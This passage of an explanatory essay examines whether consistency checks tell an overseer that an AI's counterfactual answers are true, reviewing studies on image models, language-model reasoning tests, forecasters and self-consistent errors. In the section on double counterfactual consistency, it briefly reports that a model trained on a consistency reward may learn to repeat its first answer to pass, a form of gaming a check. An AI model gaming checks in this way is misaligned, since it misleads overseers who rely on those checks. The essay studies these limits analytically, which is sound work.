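De Sousa Ribeiro is also the first author of *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, which reports even better scores on chest X-rays. On images generated by changing a patient's recorded race, the race detector's performance differed from its performance on real images by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for the 2023 model. Yet the paper warns that the scores "should not be construed as evidence of causal validity". The variant with optimal transport did better than a similar model without it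 on changes of race, but worse on changes of disease. The paper suggests that this could be due to hidden causal influences, which the variant assumes don't exist, or to a poor approximation of the optimal transport map, and the scores don't show which explanation is right.

### Two mechanisms with the same scores

A small example shows why that warning holds even when every score is perfect. Let *p* be an attribute that is 0 or 1, let *x* be an outcome, and let the noise *u* follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Both of the following mechanisms give *x* = *u* when *p* = 0.

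- **Mechanism A:** when *p* = 1, *x* = 1 + *u*.
- **Mechanism B:** when *p* = 1, *x* = 1 − *u*.

The bell curve is symmetric, so −*u* has the same distribution as *u*. Under both mechanisms, the outcomes at *p* = 1 form a bell curve centred on 1. No amount of data on *p* and *x* can distinguish between the two mechanisms, even if researchers assign *p* at random.

Suppose we observe *x* = 2 at *p* = 0. The noise was then 2 under either mechanism. At *p* = 1, the outcome would have been 1 + 2 = 3 under A and 1 − 2 = −1 under B. Only A preserves rank, like the first mechanism in the earlier example with answers of 1.8 and 1.2.

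| Score | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual for *x* = 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Composition: distance after asking for no change | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility: distance after changing *p* and changing it back | 0 | 0 |
| Effectiveness: cases where a detector finds *p* = 1 | 69 percent | 69 percent |
| Average distance between original and counterfactual | 1 | about 1.8 |

Reversibility is easy to verify by hand. Starting from B's counterfactual of −1, the noise is 1 − (−1) = 2, and setting *p* back to 0 returns *x* = 2. For effectiveness, take a detector that reports *p* = 1 whenever *x* is above 0.5. A's counterfactual of 3 passes and B's −1 fails. This isn't a reason to prefer A, because the results would be reversed if we had observed *x* = −1 at *p* = 0, where A gives 0 and B gives 2. Over all cases, both mechanisms produce the same bell curve around 1, so any detector that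 uses only the new outcome has the same success rate on each.

An overseer who thought A and B equally likely should still think so after seeing perfect scores. The last row of the table differs between them because A changes outcomes less, but the axioms don't imply that the true counterfactual is the closest one. If B is the true mechanism, a score that rewards small changes will always favor A. Such a score relies on the least-cost assumption of the optimal-transport theorem and needs the same justification.

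### Changing a question and changing it back

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models, called double counterfactual consistency, that resembles the reversibility score. The model answers a question, makes up a change to the question and answers the altered version, then undoes the change and answers again. It passes if its first and third answers agree, so the test can be scored without knowing the correct answers.

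Suppose a model is asked how many apples Maria has if she starts with 5 and buys 3. It answers 8, changes the 3 to 4 and answers 9, then changes the 4 back to 3 and answers 8 again, which counts as a pass. Once the model has restored the original wording, it can answer the third question without using its second answer, although Lin and colleagues argue that the third answer depends on the second being correct. The model would still have passed if its second answer had been 20, just as the image model that changes nothing passes the reversibility test.

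Lin and colleagues evaluated six small open-weight models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on three sets of problems. They found some correlation between consistency and accuracy, which they show in a plot without giving a coefficient, and the relation varied with the task:

- On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent.
- On CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short Python functions, they were generally consistent more often than they were accurate.
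- On MATH, a set of competition problems, both rates were low.

Lin and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to memorized answers, but some of it could also come from the test itself. In one of their examples, a model failed because it undid its own change incorrectly, which is little evidence about whether its first answer was correct. Their software also compares answers as strings of characters, so it can count two ways of writing the same number as a disagreement. The test therefore rejects some correct answers, unlike a check against the axioms. If 70 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones passed, a pass would raise a 50 percent prior to 70 percent, and a failure would lower it only to 30 percent.

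The CruxEval result points to the other error. If a model passes on more questions than it answers correctly, some of the answers that pass must be wrong. (The two rates come from separate runs, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.)

The researchers also used the test as a filter, drawing new responses until the first and third answers agreed. This took 3.97 attempts on average. They tried it on problems from *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a system that generates variations of benchmark questions. Accuracy improved substantially for most models on the altered word problems, but on the altered Python problems it improved for the Llama models and fell for the others. Such a filter eventually produces a pass on every question, including those the model can't reason through correctly. An overseer who sees only the final answers should therefore give no weight to their having passed, though the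 number of attempts might still be informative.

Using the test as a training reward gave slightly larger gains on the word problems. But the model's first answer is still in its context when it writes the third, so it may learn to repeat that answer. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. Running the three steps separately would also help, but it would take more compute.

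The names of such measures can mislead. *RE-IMAGINE* also reports "inconsistency rates" for judgements about whether a cause was necessary or sufficient for an effect. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) defines these rates as how often a model's judgement differs from the true one. They therefore measure accuracy, and calculating them requires knowing the true judgements.

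### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Forecasts are useful for comparing consistency with accuracy because we eventually learn whether they were right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models. They used 242 questions from prediction platforms and 1,000 that they generated from news articles, all about events that happened after the models' training data ended.

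They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. They tested consistency by checking forecasts on groups of related questions against ten rules of probability. If a forecaster gives 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite, a trader could bet against both and be guaranteed a profit. The size of this profit is one of their two measures of inconsistency, and the table gives its correlation with the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

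| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The other measure, based on a statistical test, gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Overall, consistency and accuracy were fairly strongly correlated, but for some rules the correlation was weak or negative.

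Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the checks, even though it knows nothing. It passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the first two in the table, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5 is not 0.5, and a longer version of the first. On the guaranteed-profit measure, these three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy for the news questions, but only two of them did for the platform questions. Passing a check seems to be stronger evidence when a forecaster that knows nothing would fail it.

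The correlations compare whole forecasters, so they help more with choosing between two AIs than with deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They also left out forecasters that did worse than a constant 50 percent. To test whether consistency itself improves accuracy, they built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to remove contradictions. The adjustment made it more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. It removes contradictions without adding knowledge of the world, much as the AI could make its three answers about the outage consistent by adopting the leak model.

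Results from other tasks are less encouraging. In a 2023 study cited by Paleka and colleagues, Raj and others compared how consistently language models answered rephrased questions with how accurately they answered them, and found little or no correlation. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. A model that has learned such a misconception will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

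### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured which errors a consistency check can reveal. They gave language models trivia and science questions with known answers. Whenever a model's main answer was wrong, they randomly sampled 15 more answers to the same question from the model. If all 15 meant the same as the main answer, they called the error self-consistent, and otherwise inconsistent. This tests the equality axiom, the rule that a question has at most one answer.

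They then tried several ways of detecting errors, including one that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, the detector that measures variation scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This gap follows partly from the definition, since a self-consistent error is one that doesn't vary. But methods that don't rely on repeated answers, such as asking the model whether its answer is true, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

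Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The models date from 2024, and the questions were about facts, not counterfactuals. If the same pattern holds for counterfactual answers, passing a consistency check adds less evidence that an answer is true as AI systems improve.

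If a weak AI gives 100 answer sets, of which 40 are true, 50 contradict themselves and 10 come from a wrong but coherent model, a check that catches every contradiction leaves 50 sets. A pass therefore raises the probability of truth from 40 to 80 percent. If a stronger AI gives 88 true sets, 2 contradictory ones and 10 from a wrong but coherent model, a pass raises the probability only from 88 to about 90 percent. The stronger AI deserves more trust, but nearly all of that trust has to come from its track record, because the check removes only 2 of its 12 false sets.

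A second model can help detect errors that one model repeats. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference by training a detector on the second model's internal states as it processed the first model's answer. For Llama3.1-8B's answers to science questions, adding the second model raised the detector's score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. The researchers trained the detectors, both with and without the second model, on answers they had marked as right or wrong, which is information a coherence check lacks.

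If the second model had agreed with every correct answer and with only those 9.6 percent of errors, its agreement would have raised an even prior to 91 percent. That calculation depends on the two models making different mistakes. They may have learned different facts about science, but neither observed the outage. If both read the same logs and have learned from the same incident reports that servers usually run out of memory because of a leak, both may attribute the outage to a leak, and their agreement should hardly change the overseer's mind.
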